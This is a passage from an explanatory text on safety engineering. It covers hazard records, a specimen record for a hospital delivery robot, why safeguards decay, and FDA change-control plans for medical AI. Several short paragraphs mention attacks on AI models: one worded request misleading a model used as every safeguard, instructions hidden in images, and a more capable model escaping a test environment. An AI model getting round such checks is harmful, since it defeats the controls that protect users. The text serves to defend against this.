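4. **How did they test it?** The Department of Defense distinguishes verifying that a measure is in place from validating that it is effective. An inspector can verify that the robot has a second sensor by looking at it, but has to put people or dummies in its path to find out whether it detects them. The designers should set the pass mark before the test, as the AI Act requires, because otherwise they may choose one that their system has already met.
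5. **Who accepted the remaining risk?** This should be a named person with the authority to refuse, who decides before anyone is exposed to the hazard. If the only signature belongs to the manager whose bonus depends on the launch date, the assessor should ask for another.

The assessor should then test at least one documented control on the real system. For the robot, this could mean covering the second sensor and checking whether the robot stops. For a software agent with read-only access, it could mean logging in with the agent's account and trying to delete a test record.

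### A specimen hazard record

The Department of Defense requires contractors to keep a hazard tracking system that covers each hazard from discovery to acceptance of its risk. A shorter record for the delivery robot, with invented entries, might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The robot drives towards a person it has not detected |
| Possible loss | Injury or death; the robot weighs 200 kilograms and travels at 1.5 metres a second |
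| Eliminating designs considered | (1) No robot, with porters pushing the trolleys; (2) a goods conveyor behind a solid wall |
| Reasons for rejection | (1) Trolleys injured four people last year; (2) the conveyor costs $3 million in the present building. Reconsider it when the east wing is rebuilt |
| Controls | Detector: works only if people look like those in its test images. Second sensor: works only if few of the detector's misses also blind it |
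| If the hazard arises | A soft bumper cuts the motor on contact: works only if nobody is pinned against a wall |
| Tests | 400 encounters with an attendant, no misses by the detector; 400 staged misses with dummies, of which the second sensor also missed 24 |
| Remaining risk | About 0.06 hazardous events a year, if the detector misses 1 person in 1,000 |
| Accepted by | The hospital's chief executive, for six months, with an attendant beside the robot; the patients' council agreed |
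| Reopen if | The software, speed, route or load changes, or the robot touches anyone |

The reasons for rejecting the two designs that would have eliminated the hazard are specific enough to check. An assessor could look up the four injuries and ask how many injuries the robot would cause instead. The test of the second sensor is also informative if the dummies were in the kinds of places where the detector misses people.

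The weak point is the detector's miss rate. If 400 encounters pass without a miss, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the detector misses fewer than about 1 person in 130. At that rate, a thousand encounters a year with the same second sensor would produce about 0.45 hazardous events a year, or roughly one every two years, whereas the record implies one every 17 years. The chief executive was therefore right to accept the risk only for a limited time and with an attendant present. At the end of the six months, the hospital will need more data or another attendant.

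### Signs that the order was not followed

A record that rejects elimination in a single phrase, such as "not feasible", deserves suspicion, especially if the same phrase appears under every hazard. Sometimes no design can eliminate the hazard, as with sepsis on a hospital ward. The designers should then be able to explain why in a sentence or two, and an engineer from another project should be unable to find a design that eliminates it after about an hour of trying.

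Another sign that the order was not followed is a severe hazard controlled only by a warning. Suppose a health app answers questions about drug doses and displays "AI can make mistakes" below each answer. If the company's record lists that warning as the control, the company has left preventing an overdose entirely to the user, who asked because they did not know the right dose. The assessor should ask why the app answers such questions at all, or why it does not take the figures from a pharmacist's table.

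Several safeguards may also share a weakness, so that a single failure defeats them all. A company might instruct a language model never to reveal customers' addresses, and use the same model to sort risky questions from harmless ones beforehand and to check each answer afterwards. The record would list three controls, but one cleverly worded request might mislead the model in all of them. A program that compares each answer with the list of addresses could also fail, but for different reasons.

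Very small probabilities need a source, because a modern record can contain a figure as unsupported as the 10⁻¹¹ in the Therac-25's safety analysis. The assessor should ask how many trials produced the figure. To support a rate of 1 failure in 100,000 with 95% confidence, a company needs about 300,000 relevant trials without a failure, so 2,000 trials are far too few.

An assessor can also check when the records were written. If they all date from the two weeks before release, the team probably wrote down reasons for a design it had already built. The controls may still work, but the assessor has little evidence that anyone considered eliminating the hazards while the design was still easy to change.

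### Why safeguards decay

A hazard record describes a system as it was when the record was signed. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained in 1997 why systems tend to become less safe after that point. People can vary how they do their jobs within three limits. Beyond the first, the organisation loses too much money. Beyond the second, staff have too much work, and beyond the third, there is an accident. Managers cut costs to avoid the first limit, and staff save effort to avoid the second. Both pressures move the work towards the third limit, which is the hardest to see.

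Having several safeguards makes it harder to notice when staff neglect one, because the neglect may have no immediate consequence. One of Rasmussen's examples was the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that left Zeebrugge in Belgium in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep. The officer who should have checked them was under pressure to leave on time and had gone to the bridge. The captain assumed that the doors were closed unless someone told him otherwise. Captains had asked the company for an indicator light on the bridge, but it had not installed one.

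The two automatic cut-offs described earlier show how experience can mislead people. With both working independently, people face the danger unprotected once in 1,000 years on average. If a technician disables one because it keeps interrupting production, this rises to once in ten years. Unprotected exposure is then a hundred times more frequent, yet there is still about a 90% chance that the next year will pass without incident, which can make the disabled cut-off seem unnecessary.

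The number of accidents is therefore a poor guide to whether safeguards still work. The company would learn more by counting how often the remaining cut-off acts, because each time it was the only protection left. The same applies to an AI agent whose owner gradually allows it to do more without approval. If a spending limit that used to stop the agent once a year now stops it three times in a month, an earlier safeguard has probably weakened, even though no money has been lost.

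Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would solve the problem, since the same pressures would use them up. He preferred to make the limits visible to the people who work near them. Green's slides, which summarise Dobbe's lessons for AI, recommend audits, investigations and reporting systems to counter this drift. Companies can also set an expiry date for every exception, such as a disabled interlock or an extra permission, so that it ends unless someone requests it again and explains why.

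### Changes that restore an eliminated hazard

Elimination resists this kind of decay better than a control does, because there is no safeguard for staff to neglect. But a design change can quickly undo it. Suppose the company from the earlier example lets its agent answer questions from a separate copy of the order records, so that the agent cannot destroy the originals. A year later, customers want to correct their delivery addresses in the chat, so a developer connects the agent to the live database. The agent can now destroy the original records, even though its model and instructions haven't changed.

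A model update can do the same. If an agent's model accepts only text, nobody can attack it with instructions hidden in a picture. When the company switches to a version that also reads images, every picture a customer sends could carry an attack. The company may have little choice about the timing, since the developer of a general-purpose model can withdraw an old version. An update can also weaken a control that worked only because the old model was less capable, such as a test environment it could not escape.

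Wider use is harder to notice because nobody has to change the software. The hospital might start sending its robot through the children's ward, where a crawling toddler is lower to the ground than anyone in the detector's test images. Or it might open a locked service corridor to visitors while the main one is being painted. The person who makes such a decision may never have heard of the hazard record.

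Repeating the whole analysis after every change would take too long for software that changes weekly. Instead, when someone proposes a change, the team searches the hazard records for every assumption about the affected part and repeats the tests that depend on those assumptions. For an eliminated hazard, it must check again whether the hazard could arise if every safeguard failed and the model produced its worst output. The team should also check whether the change adds hazards that are not in the records.

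Some standards and laws require this work. Under the US standard, officials have to accept a risk again if experience shows that it differs from the original estimate. Article 9 of the AI Act requires regular review throughout a system's life, using data collected after its release. Under the new machinery regulation, anyone who substantially modifies a machine, including through software, takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part the change affects.

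### Change-control plans for medical AI

In the United States, a significant change to a medical device normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can take months. The manufacturer of an AI device might therefore keep an outdated model in use rather than seek authorisation for a better one. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve certain future changes in advance, and in December 2024 the agency published its final guidance on plans for such changes to AI devices.

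In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make to a device, the methods it will use to develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. Similarly, under the AI Act, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they do not require a new assessment.

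Suppose a company sells a model that warns nurses of sepsis. Its plan might allow the company to retrain the model each year on data from recent patients. Before each release, the company would test the new version on 5,000 patients whose records it had never used for training. It would return to the previous version if nurses reported more missed cases. The plan would not cover a new function that starts antibiotics automatically, because letting the model start treatment would introduce a hazard that the original design had excluded.

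If the test allows each new version's detection rate to be up to half a percentage point lower than the last one's, ten updates could lower detection by five points without any version failing. The company should therefore compare every version with the one the FDA first authorised as well as with the previous one. It should also check results for separate groups, because a version that improves for adults and gets worse for newborns can look better on average.

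A plan of this kind covers changes the manufacturer can foresee, mainly changes to the model. The manufacturer will not learn from it that a hospital has cut its night-shift nurses, so that someone who once reached the bedside within five minutes of a warning now takes twenty. The hospital has to notice this itself, and it should record in its own hazard record how quickly someone must arrive for the warning to be useful.
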